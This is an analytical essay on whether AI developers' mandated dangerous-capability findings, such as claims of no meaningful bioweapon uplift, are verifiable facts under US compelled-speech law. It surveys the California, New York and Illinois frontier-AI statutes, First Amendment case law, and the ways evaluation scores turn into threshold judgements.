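# Are AI Dangerous-Capability Findings Verifiable Facts? Evaluation Results, Threshold Decisions and the First Amendment

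## What do AI developers say about dangerous capabilities, and what does the law make them say?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models test new models for dangerous abilities and publish their conclusions at release. A conclusion about biology is often a single sentence, such as "the model does not provide meaningful uplift toward biological weapons." Developers first published such sentences voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to publish findings of this kind, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will do the same. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make a company speak, though it generally leaves the government more room when the required statement is a plain fact. Whether a state can require the sentence about biological weapons may therefore depend partly on whether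 that sentence is a plain fact.

### From a test to a sentence

The sentence usually appears in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, which includes the model's evaluation results. The tests behind this one-line conclusion can take up many pages.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm. Evaluators use four main kinds. In question sets, the model answers a long list of questions, such as why a virology experiment failed, and is scored on the share it gets right. Agent tasks test whether the model, when given tools, can reach a goal such as breaking into a test network. In expert red-teaming, specialists in weapons or hacking probe the model for hours or days and judge how much it could help an attacker. Human trials compare how well two groups do the same task, one with the model and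 one without it.

Depending on the method, the result is a percentage, a count of finished tasks, an expert's opinion, or a difference between two groups of people. None of these is itself a statement about biological weapons. Nobody runs a test in which volunteers build one, so the developer has to infer the danger from substitutes.

Developers are trying to infer uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices finish a laboratory exercise using only the internet, and that 30 of another 100 finish it with the model's help. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, and anyone with the records can check the arithmetic. But the records don't show whether ten points is "meaningful", or whether an exercise with a harmless microbe is good evidence about the ability to make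 a weapon.

Developers write capability thresholds to settle questions like these in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due. A threshold for biology might be the point at which a model can significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known pathogen. Developers set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards in a published policy called a safety framework. It also describes what happens when a model reaches a threshold, which may include adding filters that block certain answers or tightening security around the model itself. Early examples of these frameworks were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023.

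After the tests, the developer makes a threshold determination, deciding that the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or may have reached it. "The model does not provide meaningful uplift toward biological weapons" is, in effect, a public statement of the second determination. That statement depends on which tests people chose, how hard they pushed the model during them, and how they compared the results with a threshold that is itself written in words like "significant". A reader who sees only the statement can't tell which of these choices made the difference.

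### What the three statutes require

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that was broader than the later SB 53, and convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into a bill, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A law firm summary, Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists four duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send catastrophic-risk assessments to the state, and report serious incidents. Thresholds and test results belong to the first three, which deal with what a model might do rather than what has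 already gone wrong.

New York passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then amended it to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. Illinois came third with SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). All three laws follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the "same core regulatory template", and they share long passages word for word.

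The statutes apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The duties on thresholds and risk fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company with a frontier model has to publish only basic information about it, such as the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses.

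#### Catastrophic risk

Everything turns on one definition. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute to" one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of the following:

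- give "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The definition also has exclusions, one of which bears directly on biology. Risk does not count if it comes from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, the statutes' term for a general-purpose AI model. Like uplift, this compares the model with what people could get without it, but the two comparisons can give different results. A model might collect scattered published facts, put them in order and correct a novice's mistakes. The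 novice could gain a great deal even if every fact was already in a library. Whether the exclusion covers that case depends on how a court would read "substantially similar form", and the statutes give no further guidance. Other foundation models don't count as public sources, so a developer cannot use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

The definition also concerns the future, so a developer cannot observe a "foreseeable and material risk" the way it can observe a test score. The definition assigns no probability to "foreseeable" or "material."

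#### The safety framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Others are the safeguards it applies based on those assessments, its review of the assessments and safeguards before a release, and its use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

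California asks how the developer "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, requiring a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Neither state specifies where a threshold should lie or which tests a developer should run, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) doesn't either. The developer sets the threshold and reports where its model stands in relation to it.

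SB 53's preamble calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's has nearly the same phrase. The reporting is mandatory, but it is hard to see how it could be standardized when each company writes its own thresholds, and whether it can be objective is the point in dispute.

#### The report with each model

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish "summaries" of its work under its framework. The most important here are summaries of the "assessments of catastrophic risks" that it carried out and "the results of those assessments". It must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved and the "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. A developer can meet this legal duty by putting all these summaries in a system card, a document that companies used to publish voluntarily and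 in whatever form they liked.

None of the provisions on these reports uses the term "threshold determination", so it is unclear whether a company must publish that determination or only its test results. The most natural reading is that it must publish the determination. The framework describes how the developer assesses its thresholds, the assessments follow the framework, and the result of assessing a model against a threshold is whether the model reached it. A company that wanted to resist could reply that scores are results, while managers decide about the threshold afterwards. That reply seems weak, since the decision would probably still count among the "other steps", but the text doesn't clearly rule it out.

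The laws also let developers choose their own words, whereas US law dictates the wording of warnings on cigarette packets. But each statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Illinois adds a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", so its legislature evidently thought that at least some of the claims could be checked.

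A developer may redact passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. In biology, this exception could remove a lot of information, because the details an outsider needs to judge a test may be the same ones a would-be attacker wants.

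#### What goes to the state

Some findings go to officials and not to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. Internal use means use by the company's own employees and systems, possibly of a model it has not released. All three states exempt these summaries from their public-records laws, so the constitutional argument about forcing a company to address the public does not automatically apply to them.

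### Which duties are in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as the policy group Center Forward (2026) notes. As of early December 2026, it is the only one of the three laws that binds anyone.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published framework with thresholds | In force | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
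| Published summaries of assessments and results | In force | From January 1, 2027 | No separate start date, so apparently from January 1, 2027 |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | In force; to the Office of Emergency Services | From January 1, 2027; to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No separate start date; to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

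Illinois will require developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly outside audit starting in 2028, but the law does not postpone their duty to summarise assessments carried out under that framework. For a year, developers will apparently have to summarise work done under a document that the state does not yet require. The gap probably matters little, because a company large enough to fall under the Illinois law will usually already have a framework to satisfy California. According to an earlier print of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer also needs a disclosure statement on file to operate in Illinois from January 1, 2027, though that statement is a separate filing from the report on a model's risks.

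New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of these duties and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if it fails to publish a required document or to follow its own framework. In California, developers' public statements about safety are already being litigated. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced a suit against OpenAI in November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

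Federal law could change some of this, though Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three states let companies meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards. In California and New York that option covers only incident reporting, so a federal standard that qualified for it would not by itself let developers stop publishing their thresholds and results there. In Illinois the option covers the whole Act, but only if the federal rules include comparable outside audits.

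Supporters of the laws tend to present them as a way to get information from the companies that hold most of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Other states may adopt similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

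### Why it matters whether the statements are facts

All of these publications are compelled speech, meaning speech the government requires, and a court hearing a challenge must first decide how closely to examine the law. The most lenient level is Zauderer review, which applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Intermediate scrutiny is stricter and requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and regulates no more than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and narrow tailoring, and few laws survive it. A release date or a percentage of correct answers would probably qualify for Zauderer review. "Does not provide meaningful uplift" is a harder case because it contains a prediction about what strangers could do with the model and a judgement about how much help is too much. If a court considered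 that sentence an opinion, Zauderer review might not apply to the part of the disclosure that the public most wants to read.

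## What do courts mean by "purely factual and uncontroversial"?

When a company objects to a required statement, the result often depends on which level of review the court applies. Most disclosure laws survive Zauderer review, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). A required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" to qualify for that review, but the Supreme Court has never defined the phrase. The federal appeals courts have interpreted it case by case, and they disagree about what it means.

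### How a court picks the level

Courts start with strict scrutiny because a law that makes someone say a particular thing regulates the content of speech. Commercial speech gets less protection. Advertisements are the clearest example, and in doubtful cases judges ask whether the speech promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Judges disagree about what else counts as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California and eight other western states, has treated some compelled company reports as noncommercial, including reports on how social media companies moderate posts.

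Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, using the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly served it, but struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for products that would not have increased total energy use.

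That case was about a ban on speech, and judges disagree about how it applies to a requirement to speak. Some use Central Hudson for bans and Zauderer review for required disclosures. Others treat Zauderer as an exception and apply intermediate scrutiny to disclosures that don't qualify for it. Still others start with intermediate scrutiny and, if the law survives, don't decide whether Zauderer's easier test applied.

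Whichever route a court takes, the government has to justify the law once the company has shown a plausible free-speech claim. A state therefore can't rely on the lenient test unless it persuades the judges that its required statement is purely factual.

### A lawyer's advertisement and a clinic's notice

The phrase comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised in newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that those clients might still owe court costs.

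The Court held that Ohio could require the extra information because many readers would not know that "fees" and "costs" differ, and would think that losing a case would cost them nothing. It reasoned that a lawyer's constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services is "minimal" because the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly for its value to consumers.

In Zauderer (1985), the Supreme Court used "purely factual and uncontroversial" only to describe what Ohio had required. Its test was whether the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception, and it warned that unjustified or unduly burdensome requirements might still fail. The Court contrasted Ohio's rule with attempts to dictate what people profess in politics, religion "or other matters of opinion", which suggests that "factual" then meant roughly the opposite of a professed belief.

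Another part of the opinion implies that a statement can be factual even if an expert needs a long time to check it. Ohio had defended a separate ban, on legal advice in advertisements, by arguing that claims about law, unlike claims about products, can't be verified. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, replying that Zauderer's claims about the law were "easily verifiable" and that judging a product claim may mean resolving "exceedingly complex and technical factual issues".

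For years afterwards, according to *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019), some courts asked only whether a required statement was true. The Supreme Court ended that approach in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) (NIFLA). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice telling patients that the state offered free or low-cost family-planning services, including abortion, and giving a phone number. The notice was accurate, but five of the nine justices refused to apply Zauderer review because it described services that the clinics didn't provide and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

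The majority had turned the 1985 description into a condition. It added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual disclosures about commercial products, but it didn't explain how to tell a permissible warning from a controversial one. Lower courts already disagreed about what "uncontroversial" meant, as Fowler notes in *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures*, and they now had to apply it as a requirement.

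Judges use the phrase to ask at least three questions. One is whether the statement is true. Another is whether it can be true or false at all, as "this drink contains 40 grams of sugar" can but "no decent parent would buy this drink" cannot. A third is whether the subject is contested, which can mean either that people disagree about whether the statement is true or that they accept it as true but argue about the topic. A statement can pass one of these tests and fail another. The notice in NIFLA was true, and a patient could have confirmed it by calling the number, but it failed because of its topic.

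### Literal truth and the overall impression

In 2015 the city of Berkeley, California, required shops to give every mobile phone buyer a short notice about radio-frequency radiation. The notice said phones must meet federal exposure guidelines "to assure safety". It warned that a customer who carried a connected phone in a pocket or bra "may exceed the federal guidelines for exposure to RF radiation", and referred customers to the phone's manual for instructions on safe use. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued.

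No research in the court record showed that phone radiation harms people. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set its limit about 50 times below the level at which laboratory animals showed ill effects, and it accepted that a phone could exceed the limit without being unsafe. But its standard test assumed a gap of 10 to 15 millimetres between phone and body, and it required manufacturers to explain this in their manuals, which Berkeley thought hardly anyone read.

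In *CTIA* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to block the notice. The majority found each sentence literally true because the federal guidelines existed, a phone in a pocket could exceed them, and the manuals contained the instructions. It did not matter to the majority that danger was unproven, since the notice was about the FCC's precautions. The majority also found the notice uncontroversial, because it did not make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy" and the FCC already required manufacturers to give customers the same information.

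The burden was also small, since one poster or handout was enough and a shop could add its own comments. Earlier that year, a larger panel of the same court had blocked a San Francisco health warning on sugary-drink advertisements because the warning had to fill at least a fifth of each advertisement. A factual statement can therefore fail Zauderer review because it takes up too much room.

Judge Michelle Friedland, who dissented, thought the majority had judged the truth of each sentence separately and missed what the notice as a whole meant to a customer. The notice began and ended by mentioning safety, so she thought a buyer would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, and Berkeley had offered no evidence of that.

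The majority conceded that a literally true statement can mislead. That concession became important in cases about Proposition 65, a law California voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to a chemical "known to the state to cause cancer". One such chemical is acrylamide, which forms in some foods during frying, roasting and baking. California listed it in 1990 because it gave rats and mice cancer. The standard food warning said that a product could expose shoppers to acrylamide, which was "known to the State of California to cause cancer".

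The warning was true under the law's definitions, which counted a chemical as "known" to cause cancer even if scientists had seen the effect only in animals. Shoppers had no way to guess that. In a survey that the California Chamber of Commerce gave the court, people took the warning to mean that eating the food would raise their own risk of cancer. California formally agreed that it "does not know that acrylamide causes cancer in humans". In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), a unanimous three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld a finding that the warning was misleading. A statement that is true under a special definition can still fail to be "purely factual" if ordinary readers will take the defined word in its everyday sense.

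### When scientists disagree

The same judges also upheld a finding that the acrylamide warning was controversial. The warning had some support from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classed acrylamide as probably carcinogenic to humans, and from the US Environmental Protection Agency and National Toxicology Program, which reached similar conclusions. But the National Cancer Institute reported that many studies of people had found no consistent link between acrylamide in food and any cancer. The American Cancer Society and an epidemiologist who had reviewed 56 studies were also doubtful. The rodents had developed tumours at doses about 500 times the average American's daily intake.

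The Ninth Circuit found the warning controversial because it "elevates one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate", without deciding which side was right. The judges declined to define "controversial" but said the warning would meet any definition.

Their ruling was preliminary, and Covington's *California's Prop 65 Warnings for Dietary Acrylamide Deemed Unconstitutional* (2025) recounts that California tried again with two more cautiously worded warnings. But on May 2, 2025, a federal trial court permanently barred the state from enforcing the warnings for acrylamide in food. Fortin's *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* describes the ruling as landmark relief for food companies.

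Rewording had also failed in a harder case, over glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. IARC classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, which put it on California's list automatically, but the EPA and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Japan and elsewhere disagreed. Growers and pesticide sellers, including Monsanto, challenged the warning. California responded with a series of versions, each with more context. The last, from 2022, dropped the word "known". It said that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, that the EPA had determined it was not likely to be, and that "other authorities have made similar determinations". It added that a person's risk depended on factors such as the level and length of exposure.

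In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), a 2–1 Ninth Circuit majority rejected every version of the warning. The judges reasoned that even if each sentence of the last version was true, its overall message was that glyphosate is unsafe, which was "at best, disputed". They thought it made the science look evenly split when IARC was almost alone in its conclusion. They also objected to the word "risk". IARC studies hazards, meaning whether a substance could cause cancer at some level of exposure. Risk is the chance that it will do so at the exposures people actually face, and the court pointed out that no agency had found such a risk.

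The majority looked for controversy in the scientific record and in the sellers' own view, since the sellers had to convey a message they rejected. If a seller's objection were enough by itself, sellers could avoid disclosure requirements far too easily, and the majority denied in a footnote that it was relying on business interests. The sellers' disagreement counted because most of the authorities agreed with them at the time.

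The Ninth Circuit explained why Berkeley had won and California lost by distinguishing between restating an undisputed federal requirement and stating a disputed scientific finding. The distinction makes sense, but it depends on what a court takes a sentence to be about. Nobody denied that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, which is as plain a fact about an agency as the existence of the FCC's guidelines. Yet the glyphosate majority read the report of that classification as a claim about the chemical, although the Berkeley majority had read a similar text as a report of what an agency had done. It is hard to predict which reading the next panel will choose.

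After ruling out Zauderer review, the majority applied intermediate scrutiny under Central Hudson, although the Berkeley opinion had said that test does not apply to compelled commercial speech. The majority held that the warnings failed this test too, because warning people of a risk that no regulator had confirmed did not directly advance public health, and because California could publish its opinion on its own website or pay for advertisements.

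Judge Mary Schroeder dissented. She wrote that the last warning consisted of five accurate sentences and that her colleagues had found it controversial because of the disagreement it disclosed. Every product warning conflicts with the maker's wish to sell the product. She also pointed out that in 2022 the Ninth Circuit had set aside the EPA's conclusion on glyphosate for lack of substantial evidence, and that makers of hazardous products had paid for studies to create doubt. The majority replied that the concern about manufactured doubt might have some validity, but that nobody had manufactured this dispute. That is probably a fair answer for glyphosate, because regulators on several continents had rejected IARC's view. But it gives a trial judge no way to tell a real scientific debate from one that an industry has paid to create.

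The acrylamide and glyphosate panels both declined to decide whether a government with strong enough reasons can compel accurate but controversial speech. Both noted that no court seemed to have held that it never can.

### Moral judgements and frightening pictures

In the Proposition 65 cases, everyone could agree that "glyphosate causes cancer" is either true or false. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for Washington, D.C., faced a different problem in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were funding themselves by mining, and in 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies trace certain minerals in their products. If a company could not rule out that its minerals had financed those groups, it had to report to the SEC and on its own website that the product had "not been found to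 be 'DRC conflict free'".

The law defined "DRC conflict free", so an auditor could in principle check whether a product met the definition. Two of the three judges still held that the statement was not purely factual and uncontroversial. They regarded the phrase as a metaphor that made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. In their view, the message was partly a moral judgment, which tracing minerals could not prove or disprove. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He thought that a term with a published definition was factual, and that companies could explain the definition to their readers.

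The moral point was only one of the majority's grounds. It also held that Zauderer review applies only to advertising and product labels, and that the SEC had not shown that the disclosure would do any good in the Congo. The ruling removed the required phrase, but companies still had to trace their minerals and file reports on the underlying facts.

Cigarette makers made a related argument in *R J Reynolds v. FDA*. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ordered eleven new warnings, each with a realistic picture, to cover the top half of the front and back of cigarette packs. One paired the statement that smoking causes head and neck cancer with an image of a woman with a large growth on her neck. The companies argued that such pictures can't be purely factual because they provoke emotion. The D.C. Circuit had rejected an earlier set of graphic warnings partly on that ground in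 2012.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the argument in 2024. It reasoned that a picture that accurately shows what a disease looks like conveys a fact, even if it frightens people. The court also defined "controversial", which the Ninth Circuit had avoided doing. A factual statement is controversial if its truth is unsettled, if the evidence has overwhelmingly disproved it, or if its subject is by nature a live and contentious political dispute. Smoking's effects on health met none of these conditions.

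That definition separates scientific doubt from political argument and gives no independent weight to a company's dislike of the message. The glyphosate warning would probably still have failed, since a court could easily find the science unsettled. But a seller would have to show that others dispute the statement, because its own objection would not be enough. One appeals court's rulings don't bind another, so for now the same statement could count as uncontroversial in Texas but not in California.

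### The view that only deception counts

Some judges would narrow Zauderer review much further, applying the lenient test only when the government is correcting a misleading advertisement. This minority view draws on the 1985 test's reference to "the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers". Friedland took this position in a footnote to her dissent in the Berkeley case, though she accepted that her court had already decided otherwise. Under this view, if a phone shop had made no misleading claim about radiation, courts would apply at least intermediate scrutiny to a rule requiring it to post a radiation notice, even if the notice were accurate.

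Most appeals courts that have considered the question disagree. The Ninth Circuit cited a 2001 Second Circuit decision that upheld Vermont's mandatory labels for products containing mercury because the labels protected health and the environment. It also followed *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), a case about labels showing where meat came from. The full D.C. Circuit reasoned in that case that the Supreme Court had written about deception because the advertisement before it happened to be deceptive. The justices' remark in NIFLA about long-accepted health and safety warnings also supports the majority view, since many such warnings don't correct any advertisement. Even so, the Ninth Circuit requires a substantial public interest, meaning more than a trivial one, and consumer curiosity is not enough. The D.C. Circuit left open whether a lesser interest could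 suffice.

One fact that supports the minority view is that the Supreme Court itself has applied the lenient test only to misleading advertising. This influenced Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, in March 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had asked him to block a state law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. As Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the ruling, Bernal suggested that he might be inclined to call the summaries purely factual and uncontroversial. He applied intermediate scrutiny anyway, because the setting was so different from that of the original case, and left the law in force while the litigation continued.

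## Which sentences in an evaluation report can be checked?

In the conflict-minerals case, the D.C. Circuit removed one required phrase and left companies to report the underlying facts. A court could divide an evaluation report in the same way, upholding the duty to publish test results but not the duty to publish a conclusion. It would then need to determine which sentences state facts. Anyone with the test records could quickly confirm some sentences in a system card, but no record could confirm others.

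### Six kinds of statement

The table gives an example of each kind of sentence, ordered from easiest to hardest to check. The examples come from an invented report on an imaginary model called Heron.

| Subject of the statement | Sentence in the Heron report |
|---|---|
| What the developer tested and how | "We gave Heron 100 written questions about failed virology experiments, without internet access." |
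| The score | "Heron answered 45 correctly, below our pass mark of 50." |
| What the model can do in general | "Heron cannot reliably troubleshoot virology experiments." |
| What a person could do with it | "Heron would not significantly help a novice make a known pathogen." |
| Whether the model has crossed the threshold | "Heron has not reached our capability threshold for biology." |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | "The remaining risk of releasing Heron is acceptable." |

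Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, arrange claims about hacking in much the same order. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down step by step into claims about test results, such as that the model did no better than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on a set of tasks. They call the claims near the top "vague and not directly provable".

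Three tests show how checkable a sentence is. The first is what observation would show it to be false. If nobody can name one, there is nothing to check. The second is whether two competent people with the same access to the model and the records would agree about it. They may not, even if the sentence is either true or false, when neither of them can make the observation that would decide it. The third is whether the answer changes when someone changes a choice that the report doesn't mention. Two graders could agree that Heron got 45 questions right without noticing that it would have got 55 with five attempts at each. A developer can fix this by stating the choice, as in "45 correct, with one attempt at each question".

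### From the records to the ability

The sentence about method can be checked against a log. If the log showed that Heron had internet access, the sentence would be false, and two people reading the log would agree. They would have to assume only that *the log is accurate and complete*.

The claim that Heron got 45 questions right depends on the answer key being correct and the graders applying it consistently. Suppose virologists later find that the key has faulty answers to ten questions, all of which Heron was marked as getting wrong. Without those ten, Heron has 45 out of 90, exactly half. Its score has moved from below the pass mark to level with it without any change to the model, and the developer now has to decide whether half is a pass. Chance also affects the score, since Heron might get 42 or 48 on another run. Still, someone with the questions, the settings and the marking rules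 could work through all of these points.

A stable score can also be a poor measure of an ability if the benchmark covers too little of it, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing. To get from 45 correct answers to "cannot reliably troubleshoot virology experiments", the developer has to assume that the questions resemble problems in real laboratories, that one attempt without the internet shows Heron's full ability, and that reliable help requires getting about half the answers right. New results could still prove the sentence false, for example if Heron solved 90 out of 100 new problems with a search tool. But two virologists could disagree about how much a written question resembles laboratory work, and the choice of tools could reverse the conclusion. The survey recommends stating what a score is meant to show, and what decision it will inform, before treating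 a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

### From the ability to a person

The next sentence in the Heron report is about a novice, but no novice took part in the test. Here the developer assumes that novices fail because of the kind of problem in the questions, that Heron doesn't help them in some other way, and that they would follow good advice no better than the developer expects. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) separate claims about users from claims about models, noting that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that can't create it itself. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that applying a test result to practice needs its own justification, even when there is good evidence that the model has the ability.

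Whether a model "helps a novice" also has no definite answer until the developer specifies which novice and what resources that person has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker's resources, such as money, training or a laboratory, to rungs on a ladder, some of which are already in place. AI can add rungs, but a novice may still be missing too many, while a trained insider may need only one. CSIS also cites a finding that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial it cites, with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of steps. Both findings can be right, because the first measured written plans and the second measured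 laboratory work.

Some direct evidence on whether experts agree about this step comes from a study of hacking. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts about a criminal group trying to get malware into a large company. The experts were to assume that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They then estimated its chance with a model that could solve a particular hacking exercise, for each of five exercises of increasing difficulty.

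For the easiest exercise, all the final estimates were between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, three experts in one discussion group said 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other group each said 38%. The groups had the same information about what the model could do, but disagreed about what followed from it. The first group thought that a model that could complete this exercise would be a great advantage to criminals with limited skills. The other thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real attacks involve many connected problems.

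Five estimates are very few, and the experts saw the estimates of others in their own group, so the agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a later study, also found wide disagreement among nine experts who estimated how AI would change a ransomware attack. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the probability that each step would succeed, perhaps partly because damage, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, so experts may agree least about the most capable models, whose results matter most.

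#### A real sentence about uplift

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) contains such a sentence: "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Beam's developer asked 20 people to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, ten using Beam, its new model, and ten using another model, Kimi K3. The developer drew its conclusion citing the small sample and an outlier, even though it acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

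The reasoning is weak. A small sample supports very little in either direction. And because everyone in the trial had a model, comparing the two groups shows only whether one model helped more than the other. To conclude that neither model helped, the developer needs further evidence, for example that the plans were no better than people could have written without AI. Two competent reviewers could draw different conclusions from the same 20 results. The choice of comparison also matters legally, since SB 53 doesn't count other foundation models as public sources.

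One remedy is to define "material uplift" more closely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers have to look for uplift at several stages of an attack, in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and the model's instructions have to lead to success "across users with a given frequency". Two people using these criteria would probably agree more often. But someone still has to choose the frequency, and the casualty figure is also a choice. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so an attack that killed or seriously injured 70 could meet the law's definition and still fall outside the framework's.

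### From the threshold to acceptable risk

When the developer says that Heron has not reached its threshold, it assumes that *a score of 50 corresponds to the threshold's wording* and that *no other evidence outweighs this test*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that thresholds can be "fairly abstract" and describes how developers choose a pass mark that a model should reach some time before it becomes dangerous. How much time to allow is a matter of judgement. A more cautious developer might have set the pass mark at 40 and announced that Heron had reached it with the same 45 correct answers.

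A developer could avoid this by defining the threshold as a score of 50 on this test. The threshold determination would then be as easy to check as the score, but less informative. Readers would probably still take "has not reached our threshold for biology" as a statement about weapons, much as shoppers misunderstood "known to cause cancer" on food labels.

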